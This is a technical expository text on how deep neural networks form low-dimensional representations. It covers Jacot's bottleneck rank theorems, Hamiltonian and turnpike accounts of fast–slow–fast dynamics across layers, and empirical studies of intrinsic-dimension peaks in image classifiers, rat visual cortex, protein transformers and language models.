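Results that use the representation cost itself also assume that the network is wide enough. For N examples, a width of N(N + 1) is always sufficient, which is about a million units per layer for 1,000 examples. Jacot adds that a much smaller width is often enough.

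### Why low-rank weights are not enough

A layer's pre-activation is Wa + b, the vector it computes before applying ReLU. Even if the singular values of W beyond the k largest are small, Wa can vary in more than k directions when the incoming activations a are very large. For example, a singular value of 0.01 scales an activation component of size 1 to 0.01, which is negligible, but scales one of size 10,000 to 100.

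In a linear network, R2 controls the middle representations by limiting the largest singular value. Jacot hoped to prove the same for nonlinear networks but found a counterexample. The function takes three numbers x, y and z between 0 and 1. It leaves x and y unchanged and adds a(x − y) to z whenever x is greater than y, where a is a fixed positive number. All three dimensions matter, so R0 is 3.

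The function has a bend along the plane x = y. Computing the bend directly takes one extra ReLU unit, whose weights add a fixed amount to the cost (3 units if a = 1 and all the weights have size 1). Jacot's construction avoids nearly all of that cost:

1. Through the first half of the network, each layer multiplies x and y by e^ε and z by e^(−2ε), where ε is small. By the middle, x and y are very large and z is tiny.
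2. The two middle layers compute the bend and add it to z. Because x and y are so large and z is so small, very small weights are enough.
3. The second half reverses the stretching.

Stretching x and y by a total factor of S adds about 48(log S)²/L to the cost, and this amount falls as the depth increases. With 10,000 layers and ε = 0.001, x and y grow about 148-fold and the stretching adds about 0.12. With a million layers, they can grow about 7-million-fold and the stretching adds about 0.012. In the limit the bend adds nothing to the cost, so R1 is zero, but the activations in the middle layers grow without bound.

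This is only one way to build the function, so Jacot also showed that the best networks must do something similar. If their layers stayed within a fixed limit on steepness, R1 would have to be greater than zero. The argument for low-dimensional representations requires bounded activations, and this example shows that small weights alone do not ensure them. It is not an example of a bottleneck failing to form, because the function needs all three dimensions.

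### How a large learning rate closes the gap

The neural tangent kernel sums the squared responses of the outputs to changes in the weights, and each layer contributes one term to the sum. That term is the squared length of the vector entering the layer, multiplied by the squared sensitivity of the outputs to the layer's pre-activation. Jacot proved that this sensitivity cannot become too small in networks with near-minimal weights. So if the whole kernel is at most proportional to the depth L, most layers must have bounded activations.

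The learning rate limits the kernel because gradient descent with large steps cannot settle where the loss curves sharply. When a network fits its data under squared error, the kernel determines that curvature, so a step size proportional to 1/L keeps the kernel at most proportional to L. This step size counts as large, even though it shrinks with depth, because the kernel of any non-trivial function is at least of order L. Much smaller steps would let training settle where the loss curves more sharply, and activations there could be huge.

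Jacot combined the limits on weights and activations to prove that the pre-activations are close to k-dimensional in most layers. In a matrix with one row of pre-activations per data point, the (k + 1)th singular value, divided by the square root of the number of points, shrinks like 1/√L. The proof also assumes balanced weights, where the sum of the squared weights entering each unit equals the sum of those leaving it, but Jacot expects approximate balance to be enough.

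The constants in this result are far worse than those for the weights. The bound on squared activations contains a factor of e^(c/k), which is e^17, or about 24 million, for the values k = 2 and c = 34 used above. The proof applies as depth goes to infinity, so experiments are needed to test whether the result holds in networks that people can train.

### A task with a hidden symmetry

If rotating or shifting an input leaves the correct output unchanged, a network can discard the input's orientation or position. The bottleneck rank of a symmetric function can therefore be much lower than its number of inputs. On this view, a network has missed a symmetry if its rank is too high, and has learned one that the task does not have if its rank is too low.

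Jacot built a test in which the network had to predict the course of another optimisation problem. In that problem, gradient descent adjusts a vector v to match a fixed unit vector w, up to its sign. The network received the starting vector and had to predict the loss at each later step. Apart from a little noise, the loss is

‖v‖⁴ − 2(w · v)² + 1.

Rotating the starting vector around the line through w does not change any of these losses. Two numbers determine the whole sequence: (w · v)², which gives the position along the line, and the squared distance from the line. The task therefore has a bottleneck rank of 2, however many coordinates v has.

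Jacot trained a network with 25 layers, 200 units per layer and λ = 0.0002. The middle weight matrices had two singular values that stood out from the rest. Starting vectors that differed only by a rotation around w had nearly the same representation in the second hidden layer, so the network had already removed the symmetry by that layer.

Jacot also plotted gradient-descent paths using the two main directions of the sixth layer's representation. The paths did not cross. If two had crossed, the same pair of numbers would have led to two different continuations, so the pair would not have been a complete summary. The learned numbers need not equal the two in the formula, since any pair that carries the same information would work.

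This is better evidence than a count of singular values alone, because it checks what the two dimensions contain. The bottleneck also forms within the first few layers, as expected from the copying argument.

### Frequencies in convolutional networks

In *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?*, Yuxiao Wen and Jacot extended these results to convolutional networks. Each layer of a convolutional network holds several grids of numbers, called channels. Each channel is a sum of waves of different frequencies, the simplest of which has the same value everywhere. A convolution can rescale each wave and combine channels, but only the nonlinearity can turn one frequency into another. It is therefore natural to count each frequency in each channel as one dimension.

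Many convolutional networks also use pooling, which averages nearby pixels and so weakens fine detail. If pooling multiplies a wave by m, a layer must multiply it by 1/m to pass it on unchanged. The square of that weight, 1/m², is the wave's cost of identity. Without pooling, the cost of identity is 1 for waves of every frequency.

Wen and Jacot's pooling blends each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it. When that average makes up a quarter of the blend, a uniform grid passes through unchanged and has a cost of 1 per layer. Stripes one pixel wide weaken to two thirds of their strength, so their cost is 2.25 per layer. In a deep network with pooling, this difference favors moving information into low frequencies early and keeping it there.

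The convolutional bottleneck rank is the smallest total cost of identity over all ways to split the function into two steps, where the total is summed over every frequency and channel that passes from the first step to the second. As in the fully connected case, copying layers give an upper bound on the representation cost, and the next term in the expansion measures irregularity.

The theorem about weights also carries over, but when there is pooling, its proof relies on inputs in which every pixel of a channel has the same value, which is not true of photographs. Pooling also weakens Wen and Jacot's bound on activations, adding a factor that can grow exponentially with depth.

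### A reason for downsampling

Designers of convolutional networks often downsample the image partway through, for example by keeping every second pixel. If only the lower half of the frequencies is present, this loses no information, because the remaining pixels are enough to reconstruct the full grid. Wen and Jacot argue that the bottleneck justifies downsampling, because middle layers that hold only low frequencies can work on smaller grids, which saves computation.

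They also proved that a low-frequency route exists for any piecewise linear function, as long as no input is a shifted copy of itself or of another input. Constant channels store the content of the image in a standard position, and one low-frequency wave records how far the image has shifted. However, a one-dimensional signal with 784 values would need 785 channels. The proof shows that strong downsampling is possible in principle, but not how much is best.

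### What the convolutional networks kept

Wen and Jacot trained networks on four small tasks. In the table, a wave with frequency (1, 0) completes one cycle along one side of the image and none along the other, and a wave with frequency (0, 0) is constant.

| Task | Layers | λ | What the middle layers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify handwritten digits | 11 | 0.005 | six constant channels |
| Reproduce images of the digit 0 | 12 | 0.04 | three constant, two each of (1, 0) and (0, 1), one of (1, 1) |
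| Reproduce shapes filled with a fine pattern | 10 | 0.0005 | low frequencies for the shape, one of (5, 5) for the pattern |
| Predict the path of a falling ball | 9 | 0.0001 | two each of (1, 0) and (0, 1), one constant |

The classifier's preference for constant channels is weak evidence for the theory, because the network averages over the whole image before its last layer, so no other frequency could affect the answer. The finding of six dimensions is more informative, since six are enough to separate the ten digits with flat boundaries. The representation also stayed low-dimensional through to the output, which Wen and Jacot call a half-bottleneck, while the representations in the other three networks expanded again in the last layers.

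For the digit 0, rescaling the signal along individual directions in the fifth layer changed recognisable properties of the output, such as its size, boldness or angle. The phases of the waves encoded the digit's position. Weight decay had produced much the same compression that engineers usually build into an autoencoder by narrowing its middle layers.

The shapes with a fine pattern show that the preference for low frequencies is not absolute. Each image was a smooth shape multiplied by a (5, 5) wave, so all its signal lay near that high frequency. The network separated the two components, moving the shape to low frequencies and keeping the pattern at (5, 5). A linear network could not do this because it cannot move information between frequencies.

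The falling ball is the closest counterpart to the symmetry test. The network received four frames and had to predict the next four. The phases of the stronger pair of waves gave the ball's horizontal and vertical position, and the difference in phase between the two pairs gave its velocity. Position and velocity are the quantities that determine its path. The constant channel carried no information and apparently kept the other values positive so that ReLU would leave them unchanged.

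These networks had 50 or 60 channels per layer, filters as large as the image, and images whose opposite edges were joined. Image networks used in practice usually have small filters that cover a few neighbouring pixels. Wen and Jacot expect a similar structure in those networks, but their analysis leaves out the effect of small filters.

### Whether training reaches small enough weights

The theorems apply to networks whose weights are close to the minimum. Nobody has proved that gradient descent generally reaches such weights, and Wen and Jacot list this among the main gaps in their work.

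*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyzes the start of training. When the weights start near zero, the network is close to a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat and learning is slow. As the network first escapes, most layers have a rank of about one, though a few near the input may have a higher rank. The pre-activations in the low-rank layers are mostly non-negative, so ReLU passes them on nearly unchanged, as in the copying construction. At this stage, there is no expansion before the output.

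The paper conjectures that training then moves from one saddle to the next, raising the bottleneck rank each time. If so, a network could reach the right number of dimensions by adding them until it fits the data, without relying on weight decay to remove extra ones. The proof covers only the escape from the first saddle, and many networks start with weights too large for this account to apply.

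## Why the ends should be fast and the middle slow

Jacot's theorems limit how many layers of a near-optimal network can have high rank, but not where those layers are. Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, addressed this question by treating depth as continuous and calculating how fast the representation changes at each point. In their formula, the representation changes quickly in layers where it has more dimensions than the task needs and slowly where it has only the minimum.

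### A residual network with a leak

An ordinary residual layer copies its input in full and adds a correction. A leaky residual layer copies only part of its input, so the rest survives only if the weights reproduce it. With infinitely many thin layers, the position in the network becomes a number p that runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, and the representation α follows the equation

dα/dp = −L̃α + W_p σ(α).

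Here σ applies ReLU to each entry and appends a constant 1, so the last column of the weight matrix W_p serves as the bias b. L̃ is the strength of the leak. At L̃ = 0 the equation describes an ordinary ResNet, and as L̃ grows the network behaves more like a fully connected one.

Jacot and Kaiser call L̃ the effective depth because it plays the role of the number of layers. A network with a leak of 1 that runs from p = 0 to p = 10 computes the same function as one with a leak of 10 that runs from 0 to 1. The weights in the second network are ten times larger, and the training objective divides the weight penalty by L̃ to compensate.

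Larger outputs have the same effect as a stronger leak. In a network without biases, adding c to the leak without changing the weights multiplies the representation at position p by e^(−cp). A ResNet with no leak is therefore equivalent to a leaky one whose outputs are smaller by a factor of e^L̃, which is about 1,100 when L̃ = 7. The outputs of classifiers trained on cross-entropy keep growing during training, so their effective depth increases too, but slowly, because each extra unit of depth requires outputs 2.7 times as large.

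### Choosing a path instead of weights

Let A be the matrix whose columns are the representations of all the training inputs at position p. The equation for the network then becomes Wσ(A) = L̃A + dA/dp. Once the path of A from input to output is fixed, the right-hand side is known, and the smallest weights that satisfy the equation are

W = (L̃A + dA/dp) σ(A)⁺,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. Training can therefore be described as a choice of path. The best path starts at the inputs, ends near the correct outputs and needs the smallest weights along the way.

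Write ‖M‖ for the size of the smallest weight matrix that produces M from σ(A), and ⟨M, N⟩ for the matching inner product. Apart from the constant λ, the penalty per unit of p splits into three terms:

‖L̃A + dA/dp‖² / 2L̃ = (L̃/2)‖A‖² + ⟨dA/dp, A⟩ + ‖dA/dp‖² / 2L̃.

In the first term, ‖A‖² is the cost of identity, the squared size of the smallest weights that reproduce A unchanged. The last term is the kinetic energy, which penalises changes in A.

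A network with one positive unit and no bias shows how much each term contributes. If the unit's value is a, its weight has to be L̃ plus the proportional growth rate of a. If L̃ = 3 and the value doubles at a steady rate between input and output, the growth rate is log 2 = 0.69, the weight is 3.69 and the penalty is 2.27. Of this penalty, 1.5 comes from holding the value steady, 0.69 from the middle term and 0.08 from the change. Over the whole network, the middle term adds up to the logarithm of the final value divided by the initial one, however the value changes in between. This is not exact in nonlinear networks, but Jacot and Kaiser found that the term has a relatively minor role there too.

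If L̃ rises from 3 to 30, the penalty for holding the value rises from 1.5 to 15, while the penalty for the same change falls from 0.08 to 0.008. In a deep network, a long detour through low-dimensional representations therefore lowers the total penalty.

### What the cost of identity measures

As in Jacot's copying layers, a layer that copies a representation has a squared parameter norm equal to the representation's rank when the representation has no negative entries and the layer has no bias. Negative entries increase this norm. Suppose a unit holds 1 for one input and −1 for another. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and restoring both values takes a weight of 2 and a bias of −1, which gives a squared norm of 2² + 1² = 5. If the unit held 2 and 0 instead, a weight of 1 would be enough and the squared norm would be 1.

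Jacot and Kaiser proved that a local minimum of this cost has no negative entries if it remains a minimum when the network gains another unit. The cost at such a minimum is a whole number, the rank. They could not rule out other kinds of minima, but they never saw one in their experiments with full-batch gradient descent.

The cost is lowest, at zero, when every entry of the representation is zero. But then all inputs have the same representation, and the remaining layers can compute only a constant. The useful minimum is the smallest dimension from which the later layers can still produce the outputs. This dimension is essentially the bottleneck rank.

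### Speed from a conserved quantity

The penalty follows the same formula at every position p. In mechanics, when the laws governing a system do not change with time, its energy is conserved. The same mathematics applies here with depth in place of time. Along an optimal path, the following quantity, called the Hamiltonian, has the same value at every layer:

H = ‖dA/dp‖² / 2L̃ − (L̃/2)‖A‖².

The first term is the kinetic energy and the second is the potential energy, which is highest where the cost of identity is lowest. The path is like that of a ball with barely enough energy to cross a hill. The ball moves fast on the slopes and slowly over the top.

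Solving for the speed gives

‖dA/dp‖ = L̃ · √(‖A‖² + 2H/L̃).

If the path has total length ℓ, its average speed is also ℓ, because p runs from 0 to 1. The speed at the slowest layer is therefore at most ℓ, so the square root there is at most ℓ/L̃. In a deep network this bound is small, so −2H/L̃ must be close to the smallest cost of identity along the path. The speed at each layer is then approximately the effective depth L̃ times the square root of the excess dimension, which is the cost of identity minus its minimum.

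The table applies this to a task with a minimal dimension of 5. The last column assumes an effective depth of 100 and a path length of 10.

| Cost of identity | Excess | Speed | Largest share of the depth at or above this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 3.9 L̃ | 2.6% |
| 9 | 4 | 2 L̃ | 5% |
| 6 | 1 | L̃ | 10% |
| 5.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 L̃ | 100% |

At a cost of 9, the representation moves at 2 × 100 = 200 units of length per unit of p, and would cover the whole path in a twentieth of the depth. At a cost of 5.01, it moves at 10 units of length per unit of p, and would take the entire depth to cover the same path. Jacot and Kaiser call this difference in speed a separation of timescales.

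The square root comes from the leak. A direction that no weights maintain shrinks at the proportional rate L̃ and adds L̃² to the squared speed. Four surplus directions add 4L̃², which gives a speed of 2L̃. Near the input, the network can therefore shed surplus directions by not maintaining them.

Adding new directions near the output requires less weight than adding them earlier, because the leak has less depth over which to shrink them. A direction added at position p shrinks by a factor of e^(−L̃(1−p)) before the output unless more weights maintain it. With L̃ = 7, only 3% of a direction added halfway through would survive, compared with 70% of one added at p = 0.95.

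Under the speed formula, representations could still briefly become high-dimensional in the middle of the network. Jacot and Kaiser could not rule this out in theory, but they never observed it. They attribute the fast stretches at the two ends to the input and output dimensions, which are fixed and usually above the minimum.

### When both energies are infinite

The split into two energies works only if some weight matrix can reproduce A from σ(A), which is rarely possible in practice. Take a network without biases in which one unit is −1 for every input and all the others are zero. ReLU turns everything into zeros. No weights can recover the −1 from these zeros, so the cost of identity is infinite, and no weights can produce the unit's change, so the kinetic energy is infinite too. Yet the unit can decay through the leak with weights of zero. The infinities cancel in the actual penalty,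 but the speed formula becomes meaningless.

Very small directions cause a related problem. Copying a direction takes the same weight whatever its size, so a direction that has shrunk to a millionth of its original size still adds 1 to the cost of identity. Taken literally, the formula would keep counting surplus directions long after they had stopped mattering.

Jacot and Kaiser solve both problems with stabilised norms, which divide by s² + γ instead of s², where s is the size of a direction in σ(A) and γ is a small positive number. In a non-negative representation, each direction then adds s²/(s² + γ) to the cost of identity. If γ = 0.0001, a direction of size 1 still counts as almost exactly one dimension, one of size 0.01 as half a dimension, and one of size 0.0001 as about a ten-thousandth.

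Theorem 4 of the paper shows that the speed formula survives this change with a limited error. Let B be the sensitivity of the training error to the representation, divided by −λ, and let c be an upper limit on its size. With stabilised norms on the left and inside the square root,

| ‖dA/dp‖ − L̃ · √(‖A‖² + 2H/L̃) | ≤ 2L̃c√γ.

If c√γ is 0.01, the error is at most 0.02 L̃. When −2H/L̃ is 5, a layer with a stabilised cost of 9 has a speed between 1.98 L̃ and 2.02 L̃, and a layer with a stabilised cost of 5.01 has a speed between 0.08 L̃ and 0.12 L̃. The theorem can therefore be used to distinguish fast layers from slow ones, but the possible error is larger relative to the speed of the slow ones. If c√γ were 0.05, the speed of the layer with a cost of 5.01 could be anything from zero to 0.2 L̃.

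The slow layers have a bounded speed as L̃ grows only if the error term shrinks, which requires a smaller γ. But a smaller γ can increase the energies and the path length. The conclusion that nearly all layers are close to the minimum therefore depends on the stabilised path length remaining bounded, which Jacot and Kaiser assume. In their experiments, the path length and the size of B stayed roughly constant as the effective depth increased.

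### Recovering a known dimension

Jacot and Kaiser tested the theory on artificial tasks with a known bottleneck. In the first, one random network reduced 20 numbers to 5 and another expanded the 5 back to 20. They trained leaky ResNets to reproduce the combined function from 1,000 examples. These networks were 200 units wide, with a linear map at each end to match the dimensions of the data.

As the effective depth increased, −2H/L̃ approached 5 from below and the smallest cost of identity approached 5 from above. The kinetic energy was proportional to the excess cost of identity, and both were largest near the input and output. The Hamiltonian varied from layer to layer, but much less than the kinetic or potential energy.

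In the trained networks, kinetic energy was proportional to excess dimension, as the speed formula predicts. This is a more specific test of the formula than agreement on the number 5, which shows only that the networks found the right dimension. But the formula describes optimal paths, and training does not always end at the same one. The bottleneck's dimension could vary by one or two between solutions, and too much weight decay obscured the structure.

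A second task used three random ResNets in sequence to map 30 numbers to 6, then to 3, then back to 30. Networks with an effective depth of 3 had a three-dimensional bottleneck around p = 0.7. Around p = 0.3 they had an intermediate number of dimensions, which may reflect the 6-number stage. An intermediate stage is plausible at such a low effective depth because rapid change still carries a substantial penalty. The theory predicts that this stage would take up little of the depth in a much deeper network.

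### Putting the layers where the change is

A real network has a finite number of layers, each covering a step ρ of the distance from 0 to 1. The layer multiplies its input by 1 − ρL̃ and adds ρWσ(α). With 18 equal steps and L̃ = 3, each layer retains five sixths of its input. Equal steps are wasteful if most of the change happens at the ends, so Jacot and Kaiser compared three ways of choosing them on the second task:

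- Equal steps give every layer the same share of the depth.
- Irregular steps follow a fixed formula that makes them shorter at the ends and longer in the middle. The difference is modest, since the longest steps are at most about 1.7 times the shortest.
- Adaptive steps change every few training updates to even out the relative change in each layer. If two equal steps change the representation by 40% and 5%, the rule makes the second step eight times as long as the first.

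Adaptive steps moved layers from the low-dimensional middle to the two ends. Jacot and Kaiser plotted test error against the number of layers and found that irregular and adaptive steps both gave slightly but consistently lower error than equal steps. In some experiments, adapting the steps increased training time by about 2%.

The lower test error supports the claim that these networks change unevenly from layer to layer, and the final step sizes show where the change is fast or slow. The lower error is weaker evidence that dimension determines the speed, because a rule that evens out change could help any network with fast and slow stretches, whatever causes them.

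### What expands at the exit

The expansion before the output cannot be an increase in intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer proved that a Lipschitz function, meaning one with bounded steepness, never raises the intrinsic dimension of its input. Linear maps, convolutions, ReLU, pooling, skip connections and the usual forms of normalisation are all Lipschitz, and so is any sequence of them. If the representations in the middle lie on a five-dimensional surface, the representations in every later layer lie on a surface of at most five dimensions.

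The linear dimension can still increase, because the later layers can bend the surface through more directions. Suppose the bottleneck holds one number t between 0 and 3, and the next layer computes ReLU(t), ReLU(t − 1) and ReLU(t − 2). As t increases, the output moves from (0, 0, 0) through (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 1). The intrinsic dimension is still 1, but the bent line spans three directions. Similarly, the outputs in the 20-to-5-to-20 task lie on a five-dimensional surface that can bend through as many as 20 directions.

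This also explains why some networks need no expansion. If the output is a linear function of the bottleneck, the last layer can compute it directly. Wen and Jacot's digit classifier, for example, computed its ten scores from a representation that stayed low-dimensional up to the last layer.

At the entrance to the bottleneck, a continuous network with well-behaved weights can shrink surplus directions until they are negligible, but it cannot remove them exactly, because the paths of two different inputs can never meet. *Turnpike in optimal control of PDEs, ResNets, and beyond* (Geshkovski and Zuazua, 2022) points this out for paths in ResNets. The bottleneck is therefore low-dimensional only at scales larger than the remnants of those directions, which is another reason to use the stabilised cost of identity.

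### Constant speed without the leak

Before the leaky version, *Do ideas have shape?* (Owhadi, 2020) treated trained ResNets as mechanical systems and showed that, with weight decay, they follow a principle of least action, the rule in physics that selects the path of a moving body. Without a leak, a ResNet can keep its representation unchanged with zero weights, so the Hamiltonian contains only kinetic energy. Since the Hamiltonian is conserved, the optimal path has constant speed and the weights have the same size at every depth, though in a network with L layers their squared size varies by order 1/L.

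Smirnov, Hamzi and Owhadi (2022), in *Mean-field limits of trained weights in deep learning*, work through the simplest case, a linear network with one unit. The best weight is a constant α, so each input x grows steadily to xe^α by the output, no faster at either end than in the middle.

This is consistent with the equivalence between leaky and ordinary ResNets, because the two networks describe the same process at different scales. In the leaky network, the directions that the task needs keep their size while the others shrink, whereas in the equivalent network without a leak, the needed directions grow while the others keep their size. With an effective depth of 7, the needed directions grow about 1,100-fold, so the others become negligible by comparison even though the speed is constant. Jacot and Kaiser note that this makes the bottleneck harder to observe in ordinary ResNets.

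### Turnpikes

Economists described a fast–slow–fast pattern long before anyone found it in neural networks. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, trace the name "turnpike" to a 1958 book on economic planning by Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow. A driver on a long journey saves time by getting on the turnpike, or motorway, and staying on it until close to the destination, even if this adds distance at each end. Likewise, an economy with a distant target should first move to its fastest path of balanced growth and leave it only near the end.

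Optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system at the lowest cost, makes this precise. Let x̄ be the cheapest state in which the system can remain, and T the time available. In a standard class of problems, the distance of the optimal state from x̄ at time t is at most a constant times

e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)),

where ν is a positive rate that does not depend on T. If ν = 1 and T = 20, this expression is about 0.37 one unit of time from either end and about 0.0001 halfway.

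For large T, the total cost is approximately T times the cost of staying at x̄, plus a fixed cost for reaching x̄ and another for leaving it. Jacot's expansion of the representation cost similarly begins with the depth times a dimension, followed by a term that does not grow with depth.

A turnpike doesn't have to be a single point. Trélat and Zuazua give the example of a 1,500-metre runner, whose speed is nearly constant in the middle of the race while the position keeps changing. This is a closer analogy for the bottleneck than a single point, because the representation can keep moving slowly among configurations of the same low dimension.

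Geshkovski and Zuazua show that an ordinary ResNet does not have a turnpike if the objective contains only the final training error and weight decay. Extra depth lets the representations follow the same path in smaller steps. In a 16-layer network trained on a small two-class task, the classes separated only near the output.

Including the training error at every layer in the objective gave a different result. On the two-class task, the error came close to zero after about four of the 16 layers, and the representations hardly moved after that. For squared-error losses, there are proofs in specific settings that both the error and the weights decay exponentially with depth. The turnpike in this case is the final answer, so there is no fast stretch at the end, and in principle the later layers can be removed.

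A leaky network needs weights to hold any representation in place, so weight decay penalises the representation's dimension at every layer, even when only the final output enters the training error. An ordinary ResNet has no such continuing penalty. But the slow middle of a leaky network need not contain the answer in its final form. If the output requires an expansion, the last layers perform it, so removing them would remove that step.

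## The view that dimension rises before it falls

In Jacot and Kaiser's account, a deep network sheds its surplus dimensions soon after the input. But estimates of intrinsic dimension usually rise in the early layers, reach a peak, and only then fall. This dimension peak, or hunchback profile, appears in image classifiers, in transformers for proteins, images and text, and less distinctly in the visual cortex of rats. The researchers who hold this view offer measurements of trained networks and informal explanations, but they have not proved that a peak must occur.

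### Image classifiers

Ansuini and colleagues began with a controlled set of 1,440 pictures of 40 computer-generated objects, each shown in 36 views. They retrained the last layers of a VGG-16 network to name the objects and applied TwoNN at several depths. The estimated dimension rose up to the first pooling layer and fell at every later layer they measured. At the fourth pooling layer it was about 19, although each picture is represented there by about 100,000 coordinates. Random subsets of the pictures gave similar estimates, so the result did not depend on the number of pictures.

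Ansuini and colleagues then measured 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks were AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. At each layer, they estimated the dimension separately for seven categories of image (five dog breeds, koalas and butterflies) and averaged the results. When they plotted these averages against relative depth, the curves for the VGG and ResNet networks nearly coincided. AlexNet's curve rose less.

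Skip connections cannot explain the peak, because VGG networks have none. Layer width cannot explain it either, since the estimated dimension in VGG-16 kept rising after the number of coordinates had begun to fall.

The peak comes from training. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the estimated dimension was low and almost flat from input to output. Training raised it in the middle layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer. PCA, by contrast, gave much the same curve for trained and untrained networks.

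The fall after the peak also depends on what the network learns. Ansuini and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. The estimated dimension of its representations grew through the second half of the network and almost reached the number of coordinates in the output layer.

Among the ImageNet networks, those with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to be more accurate. For this comparison, each cloud contained about 2,000 training pictures from all categories. The estimated dimension ranged from about 12 in the 152-layer ResNet to about 25 in AlexNet. Its correlation with the error on new pictures was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets.

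This correlation seems to reflect differences between network designs. When Ansuini and colleagues trained one VGG-16 design 50 times on a smaller set of images, starting from different random weights, the correlation disappeared, probably because accuracy hardly varied between runs. The comparison covers only the last hidden layer, so it is not evidence that a higher peak improves accuracy.

### Why the estimate might rise

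Ansuini and colleagues suggest that the estimated dimension starts low because a few irrelevant properties, such as overall brightness, dominate the differences between photographs. The first layers remove this variation, and the estimate rises as the remaining differences begin to affect it.

The effect follows from the way TwoNN uses neighbours. Suppose 1,000 points lie on a strip 10,000 units long and 1 unit wide. The points are about 10 units apart on average along the strip, so a point's nearest neighbours are almost always ahead of it or behind it, and TwoNN estimates a dimension close to 1. If a layer shrinks the strip to a 1-by-1 square, the neighbours lie in every direction and the estimate rises to about 2, even though the strip was already two-dimensional.

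To test this explanation, Ansuini and colleagues changed the brightness of handwritten digits. For each image, they drew a random number between 0 and 100 and added it to every pixel. This stretched the cloud of images in a single direction, and the estimated dimension at the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A small network trained on the original digits had shown no initial rise in dimension. In a network of the same design trained on the altered digits, dimension rose and then fell, and the network still classified about 98% of the altered digits correctly.

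The second network also trained with different settings and made 25 times as many passes through its data, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. It is still good evidence that irrelevant variation can produce a peak, but not that such variation produces the whole peak in networks trained on photographs.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* similarly attributes rising estimates to measuring a surface from a limited number of points. If so, the estimated dimension can rise even though ordinary layers cannot increase the intrinsic dimension itself, as Schulte and Rügamer proved.

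### Rat visual cortex

The idea that early layers discard brightness came partly from neuroscience. In rats, signals about objects pass through a series of visual areas, and neurons in the later ones carry less information about brightness and contrast. Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, looked for the dimension peak in the rat and for the loss of brightness information in VGG-16.

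The rat data came from earlier recordings of 131 to 260 neurons in each of four areas. The anaesthetised rats had seen 10 objects in 38 views each, which gave 380 points per area. Each point represented one view, and each of its coordinates was one neuron's average response to that view.

The TwoNN estimate was lowest in V1 (the first area), highest in LI (the third) and somewhat lower in LL (the fourth). This order did not depend on the number of neurons included. The fall from LI to LL was much smaller than the fall in image classifiers. Muratore and colleagues point out that the rat has at least one further visual area, which they did not record. The evidence for a fall therefore comes from a single pair of areas.

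One study of VGG-16 measured how much a single unit's activation revealed about the part of the image it responds to. Training removed most of the brightness information in the first layer. Contrast information grew until the third convolutional layer, then dropped below its level in an untrained network. Information about the direction of edges peaked in the fifth convolutional layer.

When Muratore and colleagues kept the trained weights in the early layers and gave the later ones random weights, contrast information grew through the random convolutional layers. Its loss in the fully trained network was therefore not a by-product of the network's design.

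These results support the brightness explanation better than the general view that early layers discard irrelevant detail, because information about contrast and edges increases at first. However, the results concern single units, and brightness could be hard to read from any one unit but still be available from many units together.

### Proteins and pictures

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues extended the measurements to transformers that learn without labels in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023). ESM-2, a family of protein models, learns to fill in missing amino acids, and Image GPT learns to predict a picture one pixel at a time. At each layer, Valeriani and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each protein or picture into one point. In a separate test on an image classifier, this averaging lowered the dimension estimates but preserved the shape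 of the curve.

| Model | Parameters | Coordinates per token | Estimate at first peak | Estimate after first peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million | 480 | about 20 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 1,280 | about 25 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 2,560 | about 32 | 5 to 7 |
| Image GPT, small | 76 million | 512 | about 25 | falls towards the output |
| Image GPT, medium | 455 million | 1,024 | 28 | 22, then a second peak |
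| Image GPT, large | 1.4 billion | 1,536 | 32 | 22, then a second peak |

In the protein models, the peak takes up about the first third of the layers. The estimate then stays low for more than half of the network and rises near the output to roughly its value at the input. Valeriani and colleagues attribute this last rise to the training task, which requires the model to recover individual amino acids. Four other protein models had the same three phases.

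This profile departs from the bottleneck theory mainly in its initial rise. After the peak, it resembles the profile that the theory predicts, with a long flat stretch and an expansion at the end. The dimension in the flat stretch hardly depends on the width of the network, as one would expect if the data determined it. Elena Facco and colleagues had earlier found a similar dimension of 6 to 12 by comparing protein sequences directly, without a neural network.

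The minimum that Doimo described in image GPT lies about two fifths of the way through the two larger models. In these models, the second peak is lower and broader than the first. Valeriani and colleagues compare the models to an autoencoder whose second half reverses the work of the first. They also compare the first expansion to kernel methods, which create many nonlinear combinations of the inputs so that a simple rule can work on them. Both comparisons are plausible, but the measurements do not test them.

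Not every transformer fits this description. In a preliminary test on sentences from film reviews, the dimension of the representations in Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, had three peaks and two minima across the layers.

### Language models

Cheng and colleagues made the fullest case for a peak in dimension in language models. They tested OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B on text from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books, papers and code. They drew five separate samples from each source, and the last-token vectors from each sample formed one cloud.

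Dimension peaked at nearly the same depth for all three sources, though the peak was lower for the novels. Every model also had a second peak near the output, usually smaller than the first but equally high in OLMo. For Pythia and OPT, sequences of 128 tokens gave results very similar to those from the original 20-token sequences.

Cheng and colleagues estimated dimension with Gride, which compares each point's distances to two of its neighbours, usually about the 32nd and 64th. Halving or doubling this range changed the estimates little, so the peak does not come from the very small distances at which noise has the most influence.

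Shuffling the words removed most of the peak. Shuffled text keeps the word frequencies of the original but loses its grammar and coherent meaning, and the estimated dimension of its representations stayed low throughout the network. Untrained models had no peak even on ordinary text. The peak thus requires both a trained model and text with the structure the model has learned.

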